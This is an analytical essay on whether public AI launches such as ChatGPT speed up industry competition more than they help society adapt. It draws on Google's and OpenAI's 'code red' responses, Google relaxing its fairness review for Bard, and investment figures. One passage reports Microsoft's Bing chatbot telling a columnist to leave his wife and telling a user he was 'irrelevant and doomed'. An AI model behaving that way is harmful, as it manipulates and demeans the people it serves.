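# Do public AI releases speed up the race more than they help society adapt?

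## What the question compares

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language, to the public. OpenAI (2022) described the launch as a free research preview to gather feedback from users. Before the end of the year, Google had declared a "code red", an internal order to move staff onto an urgent competitive threat (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Investors put large sums into the industry. People outside the industry noticed too. In *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile of one of OpenAI's competitors, Billy Perrigo wrote that ChatGPT "woke regulators up" to the possibility that advanced AI, badly handled, could be catastrophic.

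So one event affected safety in two opposite ways. Competitors and investors learned that a chatbot of this quality was possible and that the public wanted it, which gave them a reason to hurry. Governments, schools, employers and ordinary users had a reason to prepare once they learned roughly the same thing. Few people deny that both effects exist. People disagree about how large each effect is, and the disagreement is easily muddled because they use "race" and "adaptation" to mean several different things.

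### Terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached at the time. According to OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), ChatGPT ran on one at its launch. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of such models, uses nearly the same definition. So does the British government, whose wording *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adopts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The first definition works better for a question about competition, because rivals learn something new from a launch when the model is close to the best in existence, whether or not it is dangerous.

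In a race, developers or states move faster, or take less care, because they fear a rival will get ahead. In December 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and delayed the company's advertising plans so that staff could work on ChatGPT. A company that keeps its launch date but drops a month of safety tests for fear of a rival is also racing.

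Acceleration is how much sooner new AI capabilities arrive than they would have without a particular event. If a launch attracts money that lets a rival finish its next model in March instead of June, the acceleration is three months for that model. It may be much less for the field as a whole if another company would have reached the same level in April.

Adaptation means changes in laws, institutions, defences, skills and beliefs that reduce the harm or raise the benefit from AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and then wider damage. Withholding a model or releasing it in stages acts on the first two steps, development and spread. Adaptation takes those steps as given and acts on the later ones. The paper's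 running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages, fraudulent emails aimed at a particular person. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise the emails, or plant false documents on its servers so that a thief who gets in learns less. The paper also distinguishes reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears, from proactive adaptation, which anticipates it. A release can help with either, but reactive adaptation cannot start until people are using the technology.

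The counterfactual is what would have happened without the release. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, offered one for ChatGPT in September 2025, when he said that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He has an obvious interest in saying that Google was close behind. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same anyway. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged it to be high among frontier developers, because a handful of them can often match a new system within months. High replaceability reduces both a release's effect on the race and its effect on how society adapts. If Google's chatbot really was a few months away, ChatGPT alarmed rival companies and alerted the public only about a few months earlier than would have happened anyway.

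A capability overhang is a gap between what AI can already do and what people know about or use. The gap may later close suddenly. The model series behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, so for most of that year the general public had little idea of what it could do. OpenAI's 2026 essay uses the term slightly differently, for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. A release does not close that gap by itself. Three years after ChatGPT launched, its typical "power user" drew on seven times as much computation as the typical user, according to OpenAI's data.

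### What each form of disclosure reveals

Developers have more options than releasing a model or keeping it secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. These levels describe who can operate a system, which is somewhat different from what outsiders learn about it. Four categories are enough to describe what outsiders learn: internal use only, announcement without release, restricted release and public release.

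Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but kept it for internal safety testing, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid triggering a race. Outsiders learn almost nothing about a system that is only used internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that such a system produces none of the user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage or scrutiny by competitors that a system on the market does. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to give regulators quarterly summaries about internal use, but the summaries are confidential and neither law provides an independent way to check them. Rivals probably learn more than the public does, since researchers change employers. Goldman mentions dozens of top OpenAI researchers who had left for two competitors by late 2025.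 A period of internal use is also hard to avoid. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the companies developing the most advanced future systems will use them internally first.

In an announcement without release, a developer publishes what a model can do but does not let the public use it. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the company published detailed results on standard tests, or benchmarks, before any release. Rivals and the public both learn from such results that a given level of capability is attainable, but nobody outside the company can try the model on their own tasks, so most people have to take the developer's word for it.

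Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose more about the models they use internally, but they warn that some details, such as a large shift of computing power toward internal work, could lead competitors to speed up their own internal research. They propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive figures confidentially to regulators or trusted third parties. If that works, developers can warn the authorities without informing their rivals. This largely removes the trade-off for the authorities, but not for teachers, employers and voters, who don't receive the confidential reports.

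A restricted release gives the model to chosen organisations or vetted users. Anthropic released Mythos this way as well, launching Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let a small group of partners, among them Apple, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, use the model for cyber defence. OpenAI has offered its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to qualifying defenders in tiers. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) describe the benefit as a head start for defenders. They draw on the "adaptation buffer", Helen Toner's term in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the limited time between when a capability appears in frontier models and when it 
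becomes available to everyone, including people who would misuse it. Ee and Kraprayoon say that, based on past trends, open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about eight months behind the frontier. The partners in a restricted release learn a great deal during those months, while everyone else has only an announcement to go on. Ee and Kraprayoon concede that managed access makes it difficult to verify whether Mythos is the "game-changing" innovation that Anthropic describes.

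A public release makes the model available to anyone who signs up or pays. People can then test the developer's claims, including unflattering ones. For example, OpenAI admitted in its launch post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding nonsense, and any user could check this. Rivals get a product to study and evidence of demand, which benchmark scores can't provide. The demand seems to have surprised OpenAI itself, which later described its shock at how quickly people took up ChatGPT.

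How much more rivals get depends on how the developer releases the model. Under what the researcher Toby Shevlane called structured access, the developer keeps the model behind an interface it controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes this approach as letting the developer enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, competitors get the model itself and the developer cannot take it back.

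### Three kinds of race

A public release can speed up one part of the AI race and leave the others largely unaffected, but much writing on the subject treats the race as a single thing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, uses one definition for both developers and "state-like actors" that compete for strategic or economic advantage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) distinguishes more usefully between being first to develop a technology, to deploy it and to control it.

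Companies race to ship products, and both code reds belong mainly to this race. Pichai said that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" in 2022 and that people would not have been okay with Google putting it out, which suggests that ChatGPT changed when Google showed its technology to users more than it changed the technology. The danger in a product race is haste. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations. That can happen even when the acceleration, as defined above, is zero.

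Companies also race to build stronger models, mostly out of public view, and AI systems increasingly do part of the research. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI's goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Product launches help fund this race. According to Goldman, OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion in late 2025 and needed growing subscription revenue to satisfy its investors. Launches could conceivably slow the race at times, since an engineer reassigned to improve a chatbot during a code red is not working on the next generation of models.

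The race between states has fewer restraints than the race between companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would shorten the time for work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), divert money from safety research and make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. The paper adds that regulation can sometimes hold back a race to the bottom among companies, but that this is difficult beyond a country's borders. Perrigo reports an example of the rhetoric around this race: Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, told a forum at the US Capitol that it would be "a chronically stupid thing" for the United States to underestimate China on AI. A consumer chatbot matters to this race mainly if a government takes it as a sign of how far ahead the other country is.

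### How much faster adaptation would have to run

The two effects of a release become comparable if both are measured in time. The following calculation is this reference's own illustration, and it comes from no published estimate. Let T be the number of weeks left before some dangerous capability arrives if the release does not happen, and let a be the number of weeks that the release removes. Let r0 be the speed at which society adapts without the release, and r1 the speed with it. Without the release, society completes an amount r0 × T of adaptation before the capability arrives. With the release, it completes r1 × (T − a). The release therefore leaves society better prepared if

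r1/r0 > T/(T − a).

The table shows how much faster society has to adapt to offset the release's effect on the race. Four and sixteen weeks are example values. Estimating the real figure for ChatGPT requires evidence about investment and model progress.

| Time left without the release (T) | Release removes 4 weeks | Release removes 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 520 weeks (ten years) | 0.8% faster | 3.2% faster |
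| 156 weeks (three years) | 2.6% faster | 11% faster |
| 52 weeks (one year) | 8.3% faster | 44% faster |

If a dangerous capability is ten years away, a public release has to help society adapt only a little to justify speeding up the race. The help required rises steeply as the time left, T, shrinks, so a person can consistently approve of a launch in 2022 and oppose a similar one shortly before the capability is due. Much of the disagreement about public releases may come from different estimates of T.

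The low percentages are a little misleading because they apply only if the faster pace lasts for the whole remaining period, and public attention usually fades. To meet the condition, the release has to produce extra adaptation equal to *a* weeks of adaptation at the old speed. If all of the extra comes in the first year after the launch, adaptation has to run about 31% faster during that year to make up for sixteen lost weeks, whether the dangerous capability is three years away or ten.

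The calculation also omits two possible effects that count against releases and could matter more than anything it includes. It counts only how prepared society is, not how dangerous the arriving system will be. If a launch leads rivals to do weaker safety work, society will face a more dangerous system with the same amount of preparation. If it draws in more competitors, the capability may appear in several places at once, including at the least careful company, and more competitors would have to sign any agreement to slow down.

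Assuming a steady rate could mislead in either direction. Legislatures tend to act in bursts after alarming events, while retraining a workforce takes years however alarmed people are. If society adapts fastest in the last stretch, when the danger is plain, then losing sixteen weeks of that stretch means losing more adaptation than in sixteen average weeks. But without releases, people might not be well informed during the last stretch. A capability overhang could build up out of public view and then close within a few weeks, so that people did most of their adapting after the dangerous capability arrived.

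## How rivals reacted to ChatGPT and later launches

How rivals respond to a launch determines whether it leaves society less time to adapt or makes the next systems more dangerous. In the usual account, ChatGPT surprised OpenAI's rivals, who moved staff onto competing products, released them sooner than planned and took less care over them. An article excerpted on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, supports the claim about earlier releases: ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". In the same excerpt, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, goes further and describes "a race to the bottom" in which products appear before anyone fully understands how they behave or how people might misuse them.

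Each link in the chain needs its own evidence, because a company can panic without shipping sooner, and ship sooner without lowering its standards. Google's reaction fits the chain fairly well but Microsoft's fits badly, although people often describe the two reactions as one story.

### Google's code red of December 2022

Google already knew before ChatGPT's release that such a chatbot was possible. It had announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in 2021, and had let limited numbers of people try it through an app called AI Test Kitchen. In September 2022, DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had described Sparrow, a chatbot that looked up evidence on the web and followed a list of rules about what not to say. Neither LaMDA nor Sparrow was open to the general public.

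Google had held back partly because it worried about the technology's power and the ethics of putting it into search, according to employees who spoke to Bloomberg for an investigation that Insurance Journal republished as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). One former employee said that even Google's engineers had trouble getting access to its most advanced models and often began brainstorming by playing with other companies' models.

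Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Five days after the launch, Carpenter (2022) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* that Alphabet had earned $149 billion the previous year from Google Search and its other web properties. He thought Alphabet had little to gain from rushing out early projects that made no money and could damage trust in the company or reduce its existing revenue.

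Google's management came to a different view within about three weeks. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022), published on 21 December, summarised a New York Times report that the company had declared a code red and that one executive considered the response to ChatGPT make or break. Employees had reportedly raised concerns about the chatbot at an all-hands meeting the week before. Google therefore seems to have been surprised, though probably more by how much people liked ChatGPT than by how it worked.

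Pichai responded by reassigning staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI prototypes and products until a conference expected in May 2023, according to the Times's account, which Li relays in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. The plans included image generators and a cloud service that would let other companies use LaMDA. Google was also considering giving early prototypes to a limited number of users, perhaps 500,000. These prototypes might have lower trust and safety standards and carry a warning that their output could be false or offensive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022).

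Google's reassignment of Trust and Safety staff, whose job is to find ways in which products could hurt people, is ambiguous. Google may have taken them away from checking products, which would be alarming, or it may have put them to work on the new products at an early stage, which would be good practice.

Pichai also called in Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, who had stepped back from daily business in 2019. They met executives several times in December and approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. By February the company planned to unveil 20 new AI products during 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023).

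Nearly all of this was product work, and much of it used a model that Google already had. The clearest change to capability research came in April 2023, when Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind. The combined lab later built Gemini, the model series that alarmed OpenAI in 2025. ChatGPT very likely contributed to the merger, but Google had other reasons to combine its two large AI labs, and it is hard to say how long it would have waited without ChatGPT.

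### Whether Google took less care

In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February and promised to open it to the public within weeks, after "trusted testers" had tried it. Google opened it in March, a little under four months after ChatGPT's launch. By itself, this timing shows only that Google shipped earlier.

Evidence that Google hurried comes from inside the company. In January The New York Times described an internal presentation that set out a fast-track "Green Lane" for product reviews and a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept when releasing AI. The Bloomberg investigation in Insurance Journal, which drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, reported that Google scores its products in several categories to measure whether they are ready for release. In December 2022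 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group that upholds the company's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary to pick up the pace. She said products would still have to reach 100% on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

Staff who tried Bard before the launch criticized it harshly. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a plea not to launch it, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the post. The next month members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they judged that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. She overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. Google then launched Bard as an "experiment". Employees said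 the company's leaders expected that label to make the public more forgiving.

Gennai disputes part of this. She says that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Her account differs on who made the decision, but it does not contradict the claim that the reviewers considered Bard unready and Google launched it anyway. Some employees believed that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. They may have been right, since a reviewer's objection does not prove that a product is dangerous.

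Google also had problems with AI ethics before ChatGPT. It had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, by early 2021. Most product reviews were voluntary, and one former employee described managers who called fairness research a distraction from "real work". Only the lower bar for fairness, the "experiment" label and the greater appetite for risk date from the code red. Gennai's remarks are the best single piece of evidence that the pace of releases lowered the bar, because she linked the two directly.

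Bard's famous mistake is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In a promotional video, the chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A ground-based telescope in Chile had taken the first such picture in 2004 (Bove, 2023, *A robot's $100 billion error*). Chatbots of that period, including ChatGPT, often got facts wrong, and a few more months of testing would not have fixed this in Bard. But nobody seems to have checked the advertisement, which would have taken a few minutes.

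Alphabet's shares closed 7.68% lower on 8 February, according to The National (2023), and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. Investors were reacting to more than an error by Google's chatbot about a telescope. The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google’s chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023) also mentions a company event that "failed to dazzle" and worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. The fall therefore gave Google's managers reason both to check their work and to hurry.

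### Microsoft had started before the launch

Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI is often mistaken for a consequence of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-billion dollar" investment on 23 January, less than two months after the launch, but the two companies were already in "advanced talks" in October 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). *Microsoft escalates talks with the chatbot threatening Google’s dominance* (Bass, 2023) noted that documents sent to investors had named the end of 2022 as the target for closing a deal. Microsoft had also invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, according to Quartz (2026).

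ChatGPT may still have affected the terms. The October reports gave neither an amount nor a valuation. A 2021 stock sale had implied a valuation of nearly $20 billion for OpenAI, and by January 2023 the figure under discussion was about $29 billion. Some of that increase might reflect ChatGPT's success, but OpenAI had also released an image generator and made progress on its next language model over that period.

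The new Bing, Microsoft's search engine with a built-in chatbot, has an even clearer history. According to Endicott's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, OpenAI showed Microsoft its next model in the summer of 2022, and the demonstration persuaded Microsoft to look for ways to put it into Bing. That model was considerably more powerful than the one behind ChatGPT. Microsoft was reacting to a private demonstration, months before the public saw anything.

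Microsoft unveiled the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and gave a limited set of users access. A week later, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, as saying that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports the company's explanation that long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

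Scott may be right about the lab, but Microsoft had already been testing an earlier chatbot, codenamed Sydney, outside it, in India, since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude and had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resemble what Roose and others saw the following February. Ben Schmidt, a data-visualisation specialist who drew attention to the complaint, said that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was going on.

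If the complaint is genuine, Microsoft had a warning more than two months before it launched the new Bing, and either missed it or decided to go ahead. That was careless and quite possibly hasty, but it is poor evidence about the effect of ChatGPT, because Microsoft had committed to the product before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT might have moved the launch forward by some weeks, but no account from inside Microsoft shows that it did.

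This history also complicates the account of Google's reaction, because part of Google's hurry in early 2023 was a response to Bing. Pichai announced Bard one day before Microsoft unveiled the new Bing, and the threat from Microsoft grew in the following weeks. By April, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its devices.

Bove also lists Baidu, China's largest search company, among those moving fast in February 2023. Baidu had worked on language models under the name Ernie since 2019. It presented a chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March with recorded rather than live demonstrations, which suggests the chatbot was not quite ready. The Chinese public got access only at the end of August, after the authorities had approved the release. Baidu seems to have rushed the announcement but not the launch, probably in good part because the launch needed approval.

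### DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek caused a later shock when it released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length before it answers, and DeepSeek let anyone download the weights. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics*, an unsigned research note, credits DeepSeek with frontier performance at a fiftieth of the cost. That figure is doubtful, because the widely quoted training cost of under $6 million was for the underlying model and left out earlier research and experiments.

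Investors reacted more sharply than they had to Bard. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, close to $600 billion, as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer of its chips than they had assumed. Such a reaction could in principle have slowed the race by making investment scarcer.

OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote on X that "we will pull up some releases", which, taken literally, means OpenAI would ship some products earlier in response to a rival. OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model, on 31 January, but Altman had already said on 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, that it would arrive in a couple of weeks. R1 more likely explains two smaller product decisions. OpenAI gave free users access to o3-mini, and in February it began to show more of the model's reasoning, which R1 already did.

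R1 had a more direct effect on research outside the large companies. DeepSeek had published an account of how it trained the model, and within days the AI platform Hugging Face started a project to reproduce it openly. Researchers could learn far more from R1 than from ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI did not release.

Officials saw R1 mainly as news about China. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and Texas soon banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that it strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. While ChatGPT had made Google worry about its search business, R1 gave companies and politicians an argument about national rivalry, which tends to make restraint harder to defend. The evidence that R1 made companies less careful is weaker than the evidence about Google in 2022. The known changes at OpenAI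 concerned access and display, and none required it to lower a safety standard.

### OpenAI's code red of December 2025

By the end of 2025 OpenAI was the company defending its position. Google had released Gemini 3 in mid-November and put it into products used by billions of people the same day. Altman sent a code red memo on 1 December asking for better personalisation, more speed and reliability, and a wider range of questions that ChatGPT could answer, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT* (2025). Hart (2025) reports in *OpenAI declares ‘code red’ as Google catches up in AI race* that OpenAI put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

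Altman's memo thus moved people from new products to an existing one. Goldman notes that Altman also promised to release, the following week, a new reasoning model that had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. With the release only days away, OpenAI had almost certainly decided to train the model before the code red, which might have brought the release forward a little.

Gemini 3 was only one of Altman's problems. Axios' *AI+* (2025) lists pressure from Wall Street and ChatGPT's own users as well as from Google, and points out that OpenAI had long underestimated how expensive its chatbot would be. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, welcomed the competition and said that it "pushes us to move faster". He said this while claiming that ChatGPT had about 70% of all AI assistant use, so even a company in the lead can evidently feel pressure to speed up.

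OpenAI's code red reallocated resources much as Google's had, but it changed the company's attitude much less. Google had gone from holding chatbots back to launching them, while OpenAI was already releasing models every few months, and its memo does not mention lower safety standards. OpenAI also delayed agents that would act on users' behalf in shopping and health, which may even have postponed some risks.

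The clearest later sign of less care came in February 2026, when Anthropic loosened its promise to postpone the development or release of models that might cause a catastrophe, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports. The change did not follow any particular launch. The revised policy commits the company to delay as needed only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A rival's progress can therefore directly remove a reason to wait. Anthropic could learn that it has lost its lead from a public launch, but also from benchmark results or a leak.

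### Timing or direction

One objection to the whole chain is that these companies were already competing, so a launch changed when they released products but not what they were trying to build. Much of the record supports this. Pichai wrote in February 2023 that Google had re-oriented itself around AI six years earlier. OpenAI was already working on GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out, and Microsoft had decided on both the investment and the new Bing before ChatGPT was public. Governments were already competing too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. ChatGPT launched a month later.

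The objection explains Google's products better than its change in standards. If ChatGPT had changed only Google's release dates, Gennai would have had no reason to suggest that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness. Google also had good commercial reasons to keep waiting, as Carpenter had argued, yet it stopped waiting very quickly. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" from the code red, and some employees believed that early public feedback would improve the technology faster. Whether or not they were right, Google had changed how much risk it would accept as well as when it would release products.

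Google might have changed its mind soon afterwards even without ChatGPT. Microsoft would still have had the more powerful model from the summer demonstration and a plan to put it into Bing, so Google would probably have faced a chatbot in a rival search engine at some point in 2023. If so, ChatGPT brought the code red forward by months. The main reason to think it had a larger effect is the demand it revealed. ChatGPT was free and open to anyone who signed up, and it gained a million users in five days, whereas Microsoft began by rationing access to the new Bing. A slower start for chatbots might have left Google's managers unconvinced for much longer.

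## How much investment and progress ChatGPT brought forward

If ChatGPT brought Google's change of mind forward by only a few months, it may have brought later AI systems forward by much less. Releasing a chatbot early does not by itself make the next model stronger. It most likely speeds up later models by attracting investment. A successful launch persuades companies and investors to pay for more chips, data centres and researchers, so developers can train better models sooner. This spending is also one of the few parts of the process that outsiders can measure.

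### Spending since 2021

Most of the money is capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centres, where developers train and run AI models. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for this spending. For investment in private companies, mostly by venture capital and private equity firms, the usual source is Stanford HAI's annual index, most recently the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The figures below are in billions of US dollars.

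| Year | Hyperscalers' capital spending | Private investment in all AI | Private investment in generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 131 | 145 | about 4 |
| 2022 | 159 | 113 | about 3 |
| 2023 | 154 | 104 | 22 |
| 2024 | 241 | 151 | 34 |
| 2025 | 416 | 345 | 171 |
| 2026 | 777 (partly forecast) | no full-year figure | no full-year figure |

The companies' plans for 2026 are slightly lower than Vanguard's figure. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $515 billion in the first nine months and expect to have spent $720–740 billion by the end of the year. The expected total is nearly three times what they spent in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*).

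The last column is rougher than the others because it combines several editions of Stanford's data. Our World in Data (2024) put generative AI funding in 2023 at $22.4 billion, nearly nine times the 2022 level, after adjusting for inflation. The 2021 figure comes from the same edition of the index, and the 2024 figure from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The 2024 figure is probably too low. In its latest edition, Stanford describes the 2025 total as a rise of more than 200%, which suggests it now puts 2024 somewhere near $55 billion. The column also leaves out publicly traded companies and any company's own spending on research, wages and infrastructure, as Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025) explains, so it doesn't include Google's response to ChatGPT.

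Generative AI funding jumped in 2023, but private investment in AI as a whole fell from $113 billion to $104 billion. Investors put roughly $20 billion more into generative AI companies and roughly $30 billion less into all the others, so in the first year after ChatGPT's release they mostly moved money within the industry. This could still have sped up work on frontier models, since a dollar probably contributes more to that work at a chatbot developer than at a maker of warehouse robots.

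Capital spending, the larger pool of money, fell slightly in 2023 and then rose by more than half in 2024. Only the smaller pool changed suddenly after ChatGPT.

### Why the build-out came a year late

*Follow the CAPEX* (2024), from Charles Fitzgerald's Platformonomics newsletter on technology companies' spending, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together invested $127 billion in 2023, the same as in 2022. The changes at each company differed widely. Microsoft spent 45% more than the year before. Google spent 2% more, which was less than inflation, and Fitzgerald concluded that "there was no infrastructure 'Code Red' in 2023". Amazon spent 20% less, and investment by its cloud division, AWS, fell for the first time. Meta also cut its spending that year, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

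The end of the pandemic partly explains this. Amazon spent $73.7 billion in 2021, much of it to double the size of its warehouse network, and ended up with more warehouses than it needed. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2023) attributes the company's lower spending in 2022 to its retail business. S&P Global (2023) reported that in mid-2023 Amazon's finance chief expected spending on warehouses and transport to fall again. Falling warehouse spending could therefore have hidden some growth in AI spending in the combined total, but it can't explain the 10% fall at AWS, which does not run warehouses.

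Construction also takes time. Fitzgerald estimates that Google's building work didn't noticeably speed up until more than a year after ChatGPT's release. More than a third of the company's 2023 capital spending fell in the last quarter. Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's finance chief, attributed that increase to the outlook for AI and promised "notably larger" spending in 2024, according to S&P Global. Google's capital spending rose 63% in 2024 and 74% in 2025.

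The record is consistent with a large reaction to ChatGPT that took about a year to show, but also with a reaction to events during that year, such as the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, on 14 March 2023. John Dinsdale, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, dates the surge from ChatGPT. The research group Epoch AI fitted a growth curve to five companies' spending from the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's launch, and found growth of 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Epoch AI chose that starting point without testing whether the trend changed then or a few months earlier. Spending figures will probably never separate the effects of the two launches, because they were only 15 weeks apart and a data centre takes much longer to build.

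Some of the growth would have come without either launch. The three companies in Fitzgerald's early series increased their capital spending by 28% in 2021, to $124 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2022). Google had put off replacing its servers, which it usually does every four years, so it was due to spend more at some point. Large American companies also had unusually large cash reserves. S&P Global (2026) calculates that in 2021 the companies in the S&P 500 held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital that year, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. It also finds that they later used some of this cash for the AI build-out.

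Spare cash helps explain how companies could afford the data centres, but it is a weaker explanation of why they wanted them. Their spending also grew faster than their sales. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet spent 12.7% of their revenue on capital projects in 2021 and 17.2% in 2024, according to Ramaswamy in *Big Tech’s Capex Gusher Tops Last Oil Spree*. Managers evidently became more optimistic about what data centres would earn. ChatGPT must have contributed to that, along with better models and growing sales to cloud customers.

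Microsoft's spending is the best place to look for an immediate effect. The company had invested a steady 13–14% of its revenue for years, and in 2023 the share jumped by about four percentage points. Fitzgerald estimates from this jump that AI added about $9 billion to Microsoft's capital spending that year. The estimate leaves out the billions Microsoft paid to rent chips from smaller cloud companies. But Microsoft's plans for OpenAI and Bing predated ChatGPT, so it would have bought many of the chips it purchased anyway. Some of the chips were also for answering ChatGPT users' questions, which helps train the next model only through the revenue it brings in.

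### What share prices registered

Investors can act on news much faster than builders can. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang tested whether ChatGPT's launch changed investors' view of ordinary companies. They used the occupations of each company's workers to estimate how many of its tasks generative AI could do. Programmers, for example, are far more exposed than most health workers, as the researchers explain in *AI and Finance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). They sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and followed daily share returns from 15 November 2022 to 31 March 2023 (UCLA Anderson Review, *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*).

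Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues built a test portfolio, called "Artificial Minus Human", that bought shares in the most exposed group and bet against the least exposed. In the 2024 version of their paper, it earned 0.44% a day in the two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, or about 5% in total, which is a large return for two weeks. Interest-rate news also moved technology shares during those weeks, so ChatGPT may not account for all of the return, but the result fits the view that investors learned something from the launch.

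The study covers what investors learned about companies that might use AI, but it does not measure how much more money went to companies that develop it. It also cannot show how long investors would otherwise have taken to reach the same view. If they would have reached it on seeing GPT-4 in March 2023, ChatGPT's launch brought the 5% gain forward by 15 weeks.

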